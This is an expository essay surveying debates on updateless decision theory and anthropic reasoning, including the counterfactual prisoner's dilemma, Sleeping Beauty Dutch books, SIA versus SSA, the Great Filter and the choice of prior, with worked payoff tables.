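Leong wanted an argument that works on people who don't care about branches that did not happen, and found it in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. In this symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a coin, asks for $100 whichever way it lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent's policy can be to pay on both results, only on heads, only on tails, or on neither.

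| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The agent's two possible selves are like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves $100 by refusing, whatever the other would do, but if both refuse, they miss out on $9,900 each. In every possible world, someone who always pays does better than someone who never pays. This is true however likely heads was. In an ordinary mugging, by contrast, *Two Types of Updatelessness* observes that whether paying is better depends entirely on the prior.

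A harsher version appears in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega asks for $1, and does $1 million of damage to anyone it predicts would have refused on the other result. One commenter said he would keep his dollar because the other branch didn't exist and he didn't care about it. Another pointed out that the first commenter had just revealed what he would have done on the other result. Omega would have correctly predicted his refusal, so he would actually suffer the damage.

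This is a serious problem for an agent that treats its response on the other branch as fixed. A CDT agent reasons that Omega has already made its prediction, so paying can only cost money. It refuses after both heads and tails, and gets nothing. Some updateful agents do better, although according to LessWrong an updateful agent gets nothing. An evidential decision theorist who has seen tails doesn't know whether they would have paid after heads. The two situations are almost identical, so paying now is strong evidence that they would have. They should pay if doing so raises that probability by more than one percentage point, since 1% of $10,000 is $100.

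A critic argued from this that the case has no bearing on the ordinary mugging. In the two-sided case, you pay because paying is correlated with receiving $10,000 in the world you are in, so you needn't care about your other possible self. In the ordinary mugging, helping that self is the only reason to pay. Leong agreed that someone could consistently pay in the first case and refuse in the second, but still thought the example refuted the principle of considering only branches that fit what you know. On reflection, Leong found that the refutation also requires assuming that your responses to heads and tails are independent. The evidential decision theorist rejects that assumption and considers only worlds where the coin landed tails.

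Leong then suggested breaking the symmetry by having Omega ask for $200 after tails, so that agents couldn't assume they would respond to both results in the same way. This makes little difference, because paying now has to raise the probability of having paid after heads by two percentage points instead of one, and it is hard to imagine an agent whose two responses are less closely related than that.

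So the two-sided case shows that what you *would have done* on a closed branch can matter, because it can affect what you receive on this one, but it doesn't show that what *happens* on a closed branch matters. Demski's ban on conflict between possible selves gives the same result, since it forbids never paying in the two-sided case but allows refusing to pay in the mugging.

Gradually turning one case into the other shows where the argument stops. Suppose Omega still asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and still offers $10,000 after heads, but offers a smaller reward after tails.

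| Reward offered after tails | Always pay, if heads | Always pay, if tails |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| $101 | +$9,900 | +$1 |
| $50 | +$9,900 | −$50 |
| $0 | +$9,900 | −$100 |

If an agent has seen tails and is sure that it would respond to both results in the same way, it gains by paying in the first two rows, even if it cares only about its own branch. In the third row, it would give up $50 for the sake of the heads branch. In the last row, which is the ordinary mugging with a fee added after heads, it would give up the full $100.

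## Copies of the agent in several worlds

In most of the muggings so far, an agent that saw tails knew both that it was in a tails world and which person in that world it was. When a world contains several people with the same evidence, an agent can know the first without knowing the second. In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) distinguishes hypotheses about the objective world from hypotheses about which observer in it one is, and describes anthropic reasoning as the attempt to assign probabilities to both together. This is difficult because worlds can differ in how many people make a given observation, and philosophers disagree about whether that number is evidence about which world is actual. If it is, copies of an agent can affect its decisions both by changing what it believes and by changing what its choice implies about other people's choices.

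### Three ways to count observers

Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she creates two people and puts one in a red room and one in a blue room. If it lands tails, she creates four and puts three in red rooms and one in a blue room. You know all this, and you wake up in a red room. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares three rules for calculating a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly "I observe *x*" favours world *w* over world *v*. Let *n*(*w*) be the number of observers in world *w*, and *n*ₓ(*w*) the number who make observation *x*.

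| Rule | Likelihood ratio of *w* to *v* | Tails to heads, on seeing red | Probability of tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | *n*ₓ(*w*) / *n*ₓ(*v*) | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Self-sampling assumption (SSA) | [*n*ₓ(*w*) / *n*(*w*)] / [*n*ₓ(*v*) / *n*(*v*)] | 3/4 to 1/2 | 60% |
| Minimal SSA | 1, if someone observes *x* in both worlds | 1 to 1 | 50% |

SIA weights each world by the number of people in it who see red, while SSA weights it by their share of the population. SSA treats you as a random member of a *reference class*, which here includes everyone in the world. The minimal version of SSA shrinks that class to the people who have exactly your evidence. They make up 100% of the class in any world where they exist, so an observation can only rule worlds out. This is what "updating" has meant until now. SIA and ordinary SSA also change the relative probabilities of the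 worlds that remain.

SIA and SSA both have consequences that many people find hard to accept. Suppose two cosmological theories fit the scientific evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. A follower of SIA will be a trillion times more confident in that theory before anyone runs an experiment to test them. This case is called the Presumptuous Philosopher, and Carlsmith, who defends SIA, thinks we should consider accepting the result. SSA's answers depend on who is in the reference class. If a hundred bystanders live in each of the two worlds above and the class includes them, the probability of tails rises from 60% to almost 75%.

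### Nine deciders or one

In a problem invented by forum member Psy-Kosh, planning and updating conflict even though no one is created or copied. *Solve Psy-kosh's nonanthropic problem* describes a version in which ten people who all want to raise money for the same charity sit in separate rooms while a donor tosses a fair coin. The donor makes nine of them "deciders" if the coin lands tails, or just one, chosen at random, if it lands heads. The donor tells each person whether they are a decider, but not how many other deciders there are, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay".

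| Deciders' answer | Donation after heads | Donation after tails |
|---|---|---|
| All say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say nay | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | Cannot happen | $0 |

Before the toss, a plan to say yea is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550, so the group should agree to say nay and collect $700. But someone who learns that they are a decider has evidence about the coin:

*P*(tails | decider) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

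If all the deciders reason alike, saying "yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. Each therefore abandons the plan, and the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

The 90% probability is hard to fault. All ten people exist whichever way the coin lands, so learning that you are a decider is ordinary evidence, like drawing a red ball from an urn. The post asks what is wrong with the $910 figure, and doesn't accept "UDT says nay" as an answer.

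One commenter explained that the $910 leaves out the cases in which you are not a decider. In those cases the coin probably landed heads, which means one other person is the only decider and their yea earns just $100, so a policy of saying yea is worth only 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190. You have an even chance of being a decider, so the policy is worth the average of $910 and $190, which is $550. UDT still counts the $190 after you learn that you are a decider, because the same policy determines what the others would have said.

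Other commenters kept the 90% probability and divided the credit for the donation equally among the deciders, as the defender of the simulation argument did with Omega's reward. Yea then scores 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and nay scores 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. Both values are a fifth of those calculated before the toss, so the ranking is the same. But it isn't obvious why the credit should be divided this way. Any of the nine could reduce the donation to zero by disagreeing with the rest, which might seem to make each responsible for all of it.

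Causal decision theorists can update to 90% on tails and still keep to the plan of saying nay. If they expect the other deciders to say nay, saying yea produces $100 after heads and nothing after tails, for an average of $10, while saying nay produces $700. But if they expect the others to say yea, saying yea is worth an average of $910 and saying nay $70, so they would also stick to the worse plan. Evidential decision theorists abandon the better plan because they take their own change of mind as evidence that everyone else has changed theirs.

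### From many deciders to the counterfactual mugging

A few changes turn Psy-Kosh's problem into the counterfactual mugging. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent share a bank account. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks some of the copies whether to pay. The copies it asks can't tell how many others it has asked, but they all give the same answer. If they agree to pay, the account loses $100 after tails and gains $10,000 after heads.

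| Copies asked after tails | Copies asked after heads | Value of paying before the toss | Updated value for a copy that Omega asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| 900 | 100 | $4,950 | $910 |
| 990 | 10 | $4,950 | $1 |
| 999 | 1 | $4,950 | −$89.90 |
| 1,000 | 0 | $4,950 | −$100 |

The value before the toss is the same in every row, but paying seems to be worth less when being asked is stronger evidence of tails. The last row is Nesov's original problem, in which a copy that Omega asks is certain that the coin landed tails. There is nobody to ask after heads, so Omega has to predict what the copies would have said.

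A defender of UDT can ask why anyone who says nay in Psy-Kosh's problem would refuse to pay in the last row. If an evidential decision theorist gives heads a probability of only 10%, their case for nay has to rely partly on worlds in which someone else was the decider, and they know that those worlds are not actual. The refuser can reply that a causal decision theorist can say nay because the group agreed to, without giving those worlds any weight. The refuser can also point out that in every row but the last, someone in the heads world really makes the choice, and any copy that Omega asks might be that person.

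Fallenstein called Psy-Kosh's problem a "probably counterfactual mugging", because the decider acts for the sake of worlds that are merely very improbable. In *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*, Omega gathers a million people and tosses a coin with a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. It asks all of them to choose H or T if the coin lands heads, but only one person, picked at random, if it lands tails. Humanity survives if the coin landed heads and everyone says H, or if it landed tails and the person asked says T. A policy of saying T saves humanity with probability 0.999. But tails gives any particular person only a one-in-a-million chance of being asked, so anyone Omega asks should think heads about a thousand times more likely than tails. If they all act on that belief and expect the others to do the same, they say H, and humanity survives with probability 0.001.

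### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The best-known puzzle about self-location, the Sleeping Beauty problem, uses memory loss instead of copies. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is. *Thirders* think she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. SIA also gives 1/3. *Halfers* think she should keep the 1/2 she had on Sunday, since she always knew that she would wake up. Both versions of SSA also give 1/2 if the reference class contains only her own awakenings.

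DiGiovanni presents bets, based on work by the philosopher Rachael Briggs, that trap a thirder who follows EDT. The bets below include a sweetener of a few cents.

| Bet | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +$15.20 | −$14.90 |
| Monday | −$19.90 | +$5.10 |
| Tuesday | Not offered | +$5.10 |
| Total | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |

The Sunday bet is worth 15 cents on average, so Beauty accepts it. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3. She also reasons that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same choice on both days and wins twice. The waking bet then seems to be worth

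1/3 × (−$19.90) + 2/3 × 2 × $5.10 ≈ +$0.17,

so she accepts that too, and loses $4.70 whichever way the coin landed. (Without the sweetener, the loss is exactly $5.) Philosophers call a set of bets like this, each acceptable by itself but certain to lose money together, a *Dutch book*.

Beauty's mistake, if it is one, is to count the second awakening twice. It raises the probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3, and then doubles her winnings after tails. In general, let *P*(*w*) be the prior probability of a world, *N*(*w*) the number of times she wakes there, and *X*(*w*) what she gains each time she accepts. She accepts if

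Σ_w *P*(*w*) · *N*(*w*)^*k* · *X*(*w*) > 0.

Thirding and EDT each contribute one factor of *N*, so *k* is 2 for a thirder who follows EDT and 0 for a halfer who follows CDT. On Sunday, Beauty would want *k* to be 1, because accepting the bet at every awakening gains her *N*(*w*) · *X*(*w*) in each world *w*.

Leaving out the factor of *N* can also lose money. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised bets that exploit a halfer who follows causal decision theory (CDT). On Sunday, she pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails. At each awakening, she pays $10 for a ticket worth $20 if it landed heads. Each price looks fair to her, but she loses $5 overall whether the coin lands heads or tails.

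| Beauty's views | *k* | Value of the waking bet in DiGiovanni's example | Value of Hitchcock's waking bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | 0 | −$7.40 | $0.00 |
| Halfer, EDT | 1 | −$4.85 | −$5.00 |
| Thirder, CDT | 1 | −$3.23 | −$3.33 |
| Thirder, EDT | 2 | +$0.17 | −$10.00 |

Each bet makes only one kind of Beauty lose. The bets can't show whether thirders or halfers are right, because both can avoid a loss by choosing the matching decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer position, accordingly argues that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty to use.

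An agent can avoid certain losses without following the best plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats two such pairings of a decision theory with a way of assigning probabilities as equilibrium concepts, which are alternatives to asking which plan was best at the start. One combines CDT with thirding. The other combines EDT with "double halving", which keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 even after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Psy-Kosh's problem shows why an equilibrium may not be enough, since causal decision theorists who expect each other to answer "yea" have no reason to switch to the better plan.

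An agent can double-count evidence without forgetting anything. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagines checking a mathematical statement that is as likely to be true as false, using a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If the calculator shows "true", he thinks he should bet at 99% odds. Now suppose a hundred copies of him each use such a calculator. If the statement is true, about 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, about one does. A copy that sees "true" is right to be 99% confident. But if it also adds up the winnings of every copy in its position, it will treat odds of 99 to 1 as 9,801 to 1, and will risk $1,000 to win $1. Under the prior, the copies together lose about $450 on average with that policy.

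### Rooms that differ only in colour

The halfer's use of EDT to avoid a Dutch book depends on Beauty having the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives a case where she doesn't. The experimenters wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, again erasing her memory in between, and toss two fair coins to choose the colour of her room each day. The first coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and the second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

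| Probability | Monday's room | Tuesday's room |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | White | Grey |
| 1/4 | White | Black |
| 1/4 | Black | White |
| 1/4 | Black | Grey |

On Sunday, a bookmaker charges Beauty $20 for a ticket that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he charges her $24 for a ticket that pays $33 if Tuesday's room isn't grey. If she buys every ticket, she loses $2 in all four cases.

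Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three of the four cases are still possible, and each includes exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders should both give each case a probability of 1/3. Two of these cases don't include a grey room. If Beauty follows CDT, she values the ticket at 2/3 × $33 = $22 and refuses to pay $24. If she follows EDT, she also takes buying the ticket as evidence that she buys one in black rooms, since her situation there is the same apart from the colour. She therefore expects to gain $18 over the two days if there is no grey room, and to lose $24 if there is. She values buying at 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she buys the ticket.

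Evaluated before the experiment, a policy of buying tickets in white and black rooms has an expected value of 1/2 × $18 − 1/2 × $24 = −$3. The evidential calculation goes wrong because seeing a white room rules out the case with a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday, which is the only case where buying in a black room loses money. The evidential Beauty therefore counts only the black-room purchases that help her. An updateless Beauty counts them all, so she buys only the Sunday ticket.

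An evidential decision theorist could avoid the loss by denying that a choice in a white room is evidence about choices in black ones. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we become more confident that she is kind to people on her right. We could even add to the example that a brain scan has shown that the room's colour doesn't influence Beauty's decisions.

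The problem doesn't depend on amnesia. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people, one for the white rooms and one for the black ones, who think alike and share a bank account. They lose money in the same way. Conitzer admits that it is less clear whether a joint loss makes two people irrational. Players in a prisoner's dilemma can also lose jointly, but unlike these two, they want different things.

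Oesterheld and Conitzer later proved that EDT with minimal SSA can match the best prior policy under certain conditions. As DiGiovanni reports them, other agents must make the same choice as you *if and only if* they have exactly your evidence, and you must care about their payoffs as much as your own. The coloured rooms case does not meet the first condition, because people with different evidence make the same choice.

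DiGiovanni gives another example in which the evidence is the same but the other conditions may fail. Ten people sit in separate cubicles. After heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and after tails they all do. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $5 after heads and loses $1 after tails. Suppose you have a red jacket and care only about your own money. Under minimal SSA, heads still has a probability of 1/2, because somebody was going to get a red jacket anyway, so the bet seems worth $2 to you. But before the toss, a policy of taking it was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to you. SIA and ordinary SSA both reduce the probability of heads to 1/11, which makes the bet worth about −$0.45, so you rightly refuse. In this case, the person who doesn't update on the number of observers follows the worse policy. Even if we wanted to choose our beliefs to make EDT work,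 we would have to choose differently in different problems.

### Letting values settle the act

Another response is to stop looking for the right probability. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that measuring how often Beauty is right about the coin supports thirders if one counts awakenings and halfers if one counts whole experiments. His *anthropic decision theory* uses neither probability and needs only the coin's ordinary prior probabilities, Beauty's values, and the fact that identical copies make identical choices.

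Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays £*x* each time and wants to raise as much money as possible for some cause, her expected gain is

1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2.

She should therefore pay up to £2/3, as one might expect from a thirder. If she cares instead about the *average* gain of the copies that exist, the factor of 2 drops out, so she should pay only up to £1/2, as one might expect from a halfer. She doesn't need to decide how likely it is that the coin landed tails in either case.

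Selfishness can also support either choice. In a version of the problem with no original Beauty, the experimenters create either Sleeping Beauty or an identical person called Snow White after heads, and both after tails. Sleeping Beauty doesn't care about Snow White's gains when they both exist. In a heads world where only Snow White exists, a *physically* selfish Sleeping Beauty still doesn't care about those gains, but a *psychologically* selfish one values them as her own because Snow White has the same mind.

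| World | Prior probability | Cares about total | Cares about average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Highest price she should pay | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The problem of choosing a reference class reappears here as the problem of choosing whom to care about. If Beauty cares about the average gain of her copies and ten other people, she should pay up to about £0.65. As she includes more people, this limit approaches £2/3, just as SSA gets closer to SIA with a larger reference class.

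Armstrong uses *self-confirming linkings* to extend the theory to agents that aren't identical. A linking is a restriction on the agents' combined choices, such as "we will both choose the same". It is self-confirming if it comes true when all the agents believe it. For example, suppose each of two Beauties has a 50% chance of valuing the coupon at an extra 5p because she likes its colour. They can still rely on making the same choice at any price below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. Between those prices, believing that they will choose the same may not make it true.

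Someone who rejects UDT is unlikely to accept all of Armstrong's premises. The prices for unselfish Beauties depend on the principle that an agent can commit its later selves to a plan, which is the argument from commitment again. For copies with no earlier self, Armstrong adds the principle that the way a problem came about shouldn't affect the choice. Armstrong argues that Beauty wouldn't pay to recover her memories of Sunday before buying a coupon, so it shouldn't matter whether there ever was a Sunday. But if an agent's past makes no difference, a critic can start from the agent that has none, argue that it should act on its updated beliefs, and conclude that all other agents should too.

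### Beliefs that need not match bets

DiGiovanni thinks Beauty can be a thirder and follow EDT despite the bets. DiGiovanni defends her choices on familiar grounds, time-slice rationality and her freedom to commit herself on Sunday, but offers a new defence of her beliefs. If the $4.70 loss were a reason to give up SIA, it would be a reason only for people who accept EDT. Someone undecided between EDT and CDT would then have to be partly a thirder, to the extent that they favoured CDT. People would also have to change their beliefs about the coin when they became more selfish or less sure that others would choose as they do. DiGiovanni knows of no other subject on which beliefs about the world should depend on ethics in this way.

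DiGiovanni also offers a positive argument for updating on the number of observers. The probability that *I* observe *x* in world *w* is the probability that I exist in *w*, multiplied by the probability that I am one of the observers there who see *x*. If I could equally well be any of the observers in *w*, the second factor is *n*ₓ(*w*)/*n*(*w*). If I was certain to exist in any suitable world, the first factor is 1, and the result is SSA. If I was more likely to exist in worlds with more observers, the first factor is proportional to *n*(*w*), which cancels the denominator and gives SIA.

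A critic in the comments objected to the assumption that I could equally well be any of the observers. DiGiovanni grants that the alternative, on which I could only ever have been the person I am, has some merit, but says it isn't obviously right. The critic replied that this is no reason to adopt the original assumption. That seems fair, and DiGiovanni claims only that SIA and SSA are defensible.

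The same critic compared SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one with the red added before the blue and the other with it added after. Either recipe works, but someone who follows both adds the red twice and doesn't get purple. DiGiovanni answered that SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do, so they aren't recipes for the same thing. If the aim is to match the best prior policy, the critic is right that the number of awakenings must be factored in exactly once, but DiGiovanni doesn't accept that aim.

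Dai also argued that agents that can modify themselves will often want to stop updating, so most decision-makers in the universe may eventually be updateless. If updating on the number of observers is correct, it is strange that hardly anyone will be doing it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents' predecessors will have bound them to a policy, whereas nobody has bound us.

An agent using UDT doesn't have to choose between these beliefs to act well. DiGiovanni notes that updateless evidential decision theorists choose policies by the prior, so it doesn't matter to them which rule shapes their beliefs. Beauty can be a thirder about the coin and still refuse the waking bet because it belongs to a losing policy. So the bets are a better argument against deciding by updated probabilities than against having them.

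### Whether a late Great Filter is good news

The *Great Filter* is the economist Robin Hanson's term for whatever stops most planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. We have already passed the filter if it comes early, for instance because life rarely begins, but it probably lies ahead of us if it comes late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless, because fossils there would suggest that the early steps are easy and the filter is late.

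In *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, Dai tests this attitude with a thought experiment about a button. A million years ago, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press the button, and tossed a fair coin. If the coin landed tails, Omega did nothing. If it landed heads and Omega had predicted that you would press the button, it set the device to destroy Earth as soon as you did. If it landed heads and Omega had predicted that you wouldn't, it set the device to destroy Earth immediately.

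An updateful agent doesn't press the button, since Earth is still here and pressing has an even chance of destroying it. Dai thinks you should press. Your policy doesn't change the chance that the coin landed heads, but a policy of pressing gives humanity its whole history in the heads world before Earth is destroyed. Late doom is therefore better than early doom, unless that history had negative value. Dai concludes that if we would rationally choose a late filter over an early one, we shouldn't call a late filter bad news.

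Two simple universes illustrate what Bostrom and Dai are each comparing. Suppose that in each universe life begins on a thousand planets, and exactly one of them produces a civilisation that spreads through space. In the early-filter universe, the other 999 never get past microbes. In the late-filter universe, all thousand reach our stage, and 999 then die out. Dai is right that the late-filter universe is better overall, if the 999 lost civilisations were worth having. But if we learn that we live there, our own chance of survival is one in a thousand, whereas in the early-filter universe our survival would be certain. In the comments, Hanson said that "bad news" meant bad for us and our descendants, given what we already know about ourselves. Another commenter pointed out that we should prefer a late coin toss to an early one, but prefer an early toss that we know we won to a late one that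 we might lose.

The two attitudes can still lead to the same policy. Suppose that the universes are equally likely under the prior, and that precautions against late disasters would give each civilisation at our stage a benefit *b* in the late-filter universe and a loss *c* in the early-filter one. Under SIA, we are a thousand times more likely to be in the late-filter universe, because it has a thousand times as many civilisations like ours. Precautions are worthwhile if 1,000*b* exceeds *c*. A utilitarian who follows UDT reaches the same condition without changing the probabilities, since a thousand civilisations would benefit from the policy in one universe and only one would lose from it in the other. Hanson used SIA to argue for such precautions, and Dai accepts that UDT can justify them too. Someone who used SIA and also counted the benefit to all thousand civilisations would be double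 counting, and would take precautions even if *c* were almost a million times *b*.

A participant asked what purpose calling news good or bad serves. Dai had no answer and conceded that the post's main claim might just reflect confusion about this. Another commenter observed that emotions are not preferences, so caring about other worlds doesn't require feeling happy about them.

Fallenstein came to agree with Dai about whether to press the button, but not about how to feel about it. A person who presses the button is safe if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, that person is about to die along with everyone else. The policy gives humanity a million extra years in the heads world, but those years are already over when the person has to press, and the only open question is whether there will be any more. Someone could reasonably press the button and still be afraid, just as someone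 could act on news of a late filter without being glad to hear it.

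## Which prior to act from, and whether it may ignore mathematical facts

In most of the cases so far, the story supplies the prior, such as that the coin is fair or that two universes are equally likely. Outside a story, an agent has held many different beliefs over its life and could have held others. To act from its prior, it has to decide which of these states of belief counts as its prior, and the answer can change what it does.

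### The anti-mugger

A simple example involves No-mega, the being that pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Refusing is the better policy if the agent's prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is above about 33%. Suppose the two are equally likely, and consider the same agent at three stages.

| What the agent takes as known | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
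|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| It has met Omega | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| It has met Omega, and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

People who recommend paying usually reason from the middle row, which includes the meeting with Omega but not the result of the toss. But meeting Omega is also an observation, so if this agent follows UDT literally, it reasons from the top row and refuses to pay.

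One defence is that thought experiments must limit which beings they include, because inventing new ones could overturn the verdict in any of them. For example, one could add someone who pays $50,000 to everyone who would hand Omega the $100. A reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* accordingly says that people normally stipulate the agent's prior as part of the problem. A real agent would presumably use a broad prior, like the universal prior, and would pay because muggers are more likely than anti-muggers.

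The universal prior gives Omega a higher probability than No-mega. Every extra bit in a being's shortest description halves its probability, and a description of No-mega has to include Omega's offer as well as No-mega's response to it. If No-mega's description is one bit longer, refusing is still slightly better than paying, with an expected value of $5,000 rather than $4,950 (before multiplying both by Omega's probability). If it is two bits longer, paying is almost twice as good as refusing.

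That is a good reason not to worry about No-mega in particular, but it doesn't justify the middle row, since the agent is still acting from the top one. The prior also matters more in UDT than in rival theories. Updateful agents with different priors will come to agree about most things if they see enough of the same evidence. Updateless agents will also make the same choices in ordinary problems, but when a predictor links the branches, each agent keeps using its original weights. One forum commenter concluded that UDT might do almost anything in a given problem, depending on its prior.

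### The prior at fifteen

Using a fair coin obscures another difficulty, because nobody has reason to change their estimate before the toss. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), the forum member MBlume replaces the coin with a marble in an urn. If the marble is red, Omega gives 1,000 units of utility to anyone who would have given up 1,000 had it been blue. The agent has spent years trying to work out the colour, and its estimate of the probability of red has gone up and down. Omega then reveals that the marble is blue and asks for the 1,000 units.

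If *r* is the probability of red, a policy of paying is worth 1,000 × (2*r* − 1), so it is better than refusing when *r* is above 1/2. Suppose the agent's estimate was 0.7 when it was fifteen, 0.4 at twenty-five and 0.6 at forty, just before Omega arrived. Paying is then worth 400, −200 or 200, depending on which estimate it uses. (The choice matters less with Nesov's stakes, since an agent that can win $10,000 and lose $100 should pay on any estimate above about 1%.)

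A commenter answered that the agent should use everything except the colour Omega revealed, but admitted that it is tricky to say what this includes. The commenter compared the problem to hindsight bias in legal cases, where a court that knows about an accident has to judge how likely it looked beforehand. The obvious date for a court to use is when the defendant acted, but the agent with the marble did nothing beforehand that would pick out a date.

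Dai and DiGiovanni discussed this question in the comments on DiGiovanni's defence of updating. DiGiovanni thinks an agent that can bind itself should use the prior it has at the time it binds itself. The reason for an agent to ignore later information is that it expects to benefit from doing so, and DiGiovanni sees no such benefit in ignoring what it already knows.

Dai imagined someone who isn't yet sure that updatelessness is right, but resolves that if they ever decide it is, they will act from the prior they have today, not the one they have when they finish thinking. Nothing seems to stop them from doing this. But once they decide, they could also reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about updatelessness. Their not knowing looks like a historical accident, which they can correct by acting as if they had known about it then.

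DiGiovanni didn't think there was anything to correct. A hypothetical younger self choosing between plans might regard acting on later beliefs as a mistake, but that self isn't the one deciding. DiGiovanni also doubted that the delayed resolution would do much good if its purpose was to cooperate with people whose beliefs resemble yours today. Your beliefs and theirs might have diverged by the time you acted on it, and your choice would then be weaker evidence of what they would choose. Another participant asked whether Dai would want a ten-year-old self to have this sort of power.

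Dai's underlying point was that people don't run a decision theory with a definite algorithm and utility function, so they can't settle the matter by asking what their theory recommends. They are moved by philosophical ideas, and nobody knows what philosophers will eventually conclude about which prior to use. DiGiovanni agreed with this description of people but didn't see how it conflicted with updating.

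The answer seems to depend on why one wanted to be updateless. If the reason is that binding oneself is useful, DiGiovanni is right, because an agent can't gain anything from binding itself until it does so. If acts are right because they belong to the best policy, whether or not anyone ever adopted it, then the date of the commitment is irrelevant, but there is also no reason to stop at the prior one held at fifteen. The same reasoning leads back to the priors held at ten and at birth, and finally to one the agent may never have held. Dai's example is therefore better as an objection to acting from today's prior than as an argument for acting from any particular earlier one.

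### The cost of staying with early beliefs

Acting from an earlier prior usually means relying on worse beliefs. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that every agent faces a trade-off. An agent that lets its acts depend on new information can respond better to its situation, but it gives up bargains with its other possible selves and lets other agents exploit the way it responds.

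Soto illustrates the second drawback with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose going straight while the other driver swerves is worth 1, swerving while the other goes straight is worth −1, both swerving is worth 0 to each, and crashing is worth −10 to each. A driver who waits to see what the other does will never crash, but anyone who knows this can go straight and win. So it may be better to commit to going straight before looking. It may even be better to commit before thinking, because thinking about the other driver could give you a reason to swerve.

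If a driver believes the other will swerve with probability *q*, going straight is worth *q* − 10(1 − *q*) and swerving is worth −(1 − *q*). Going straight is better if *q* is above 0.9. Two drivers who both start with *q* = 0.95 will commit to going straight and crash, even though each followed the best policy by their own prior. Soto quotes Demski's description of such a contest as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

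In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that UDT doesn't tell anyone to avoid information. An updateless agent responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed, and said the post had described agents as scared of information only as an illustration. The trade-off is about whether an agent's *acts* should depend on the information. In the example, either driver can safely look at the other car, but once committed, they can't use what they see.

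According to Soto, no rule about when to use information is right for every prior. An agent has to choose its rule using the beliefs it has before it has thought much, and different agents will choose differently. If a bad prior leads an agent to decide never to act on some kind of information, no amount of that information will correct the mistake.

An agent usually can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the agent in the same way as before, and if it doesn't, the agent isn't using the information. Soto allows an exception for agents that can foresee exactly which situations they will face. Suppose you know that a quiz-show host will ask you about a digit of pi, and that Omega will offer you a bet on the same digit. You can plan to calculate the digit for the host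 and to respond to Omega as if you had never calculated it. But people usually can't list the situations in which a piece of information will matter, and they may not yet have the concepts to describe them.

A commenter suggested that if the other driver has already committed to going straight, you should go straight often enough that they would have done better to agree on something fair, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. With the payoffs above, the coin is worth 0 to each driver on average. If you go straight with probability *r*, the committed driver gets 1 − 11*r* on average, so any *r* above 1/11 makes bullying worse than the coin. An *r* just above that lowers your own expected payoff from −1 to about −1.8, which is worthwhile only if it deters people from bullying you. Soto replied that it also depends on what the other driver believes, since they might have a different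 idea of fairness and might have committed to punishing yours.

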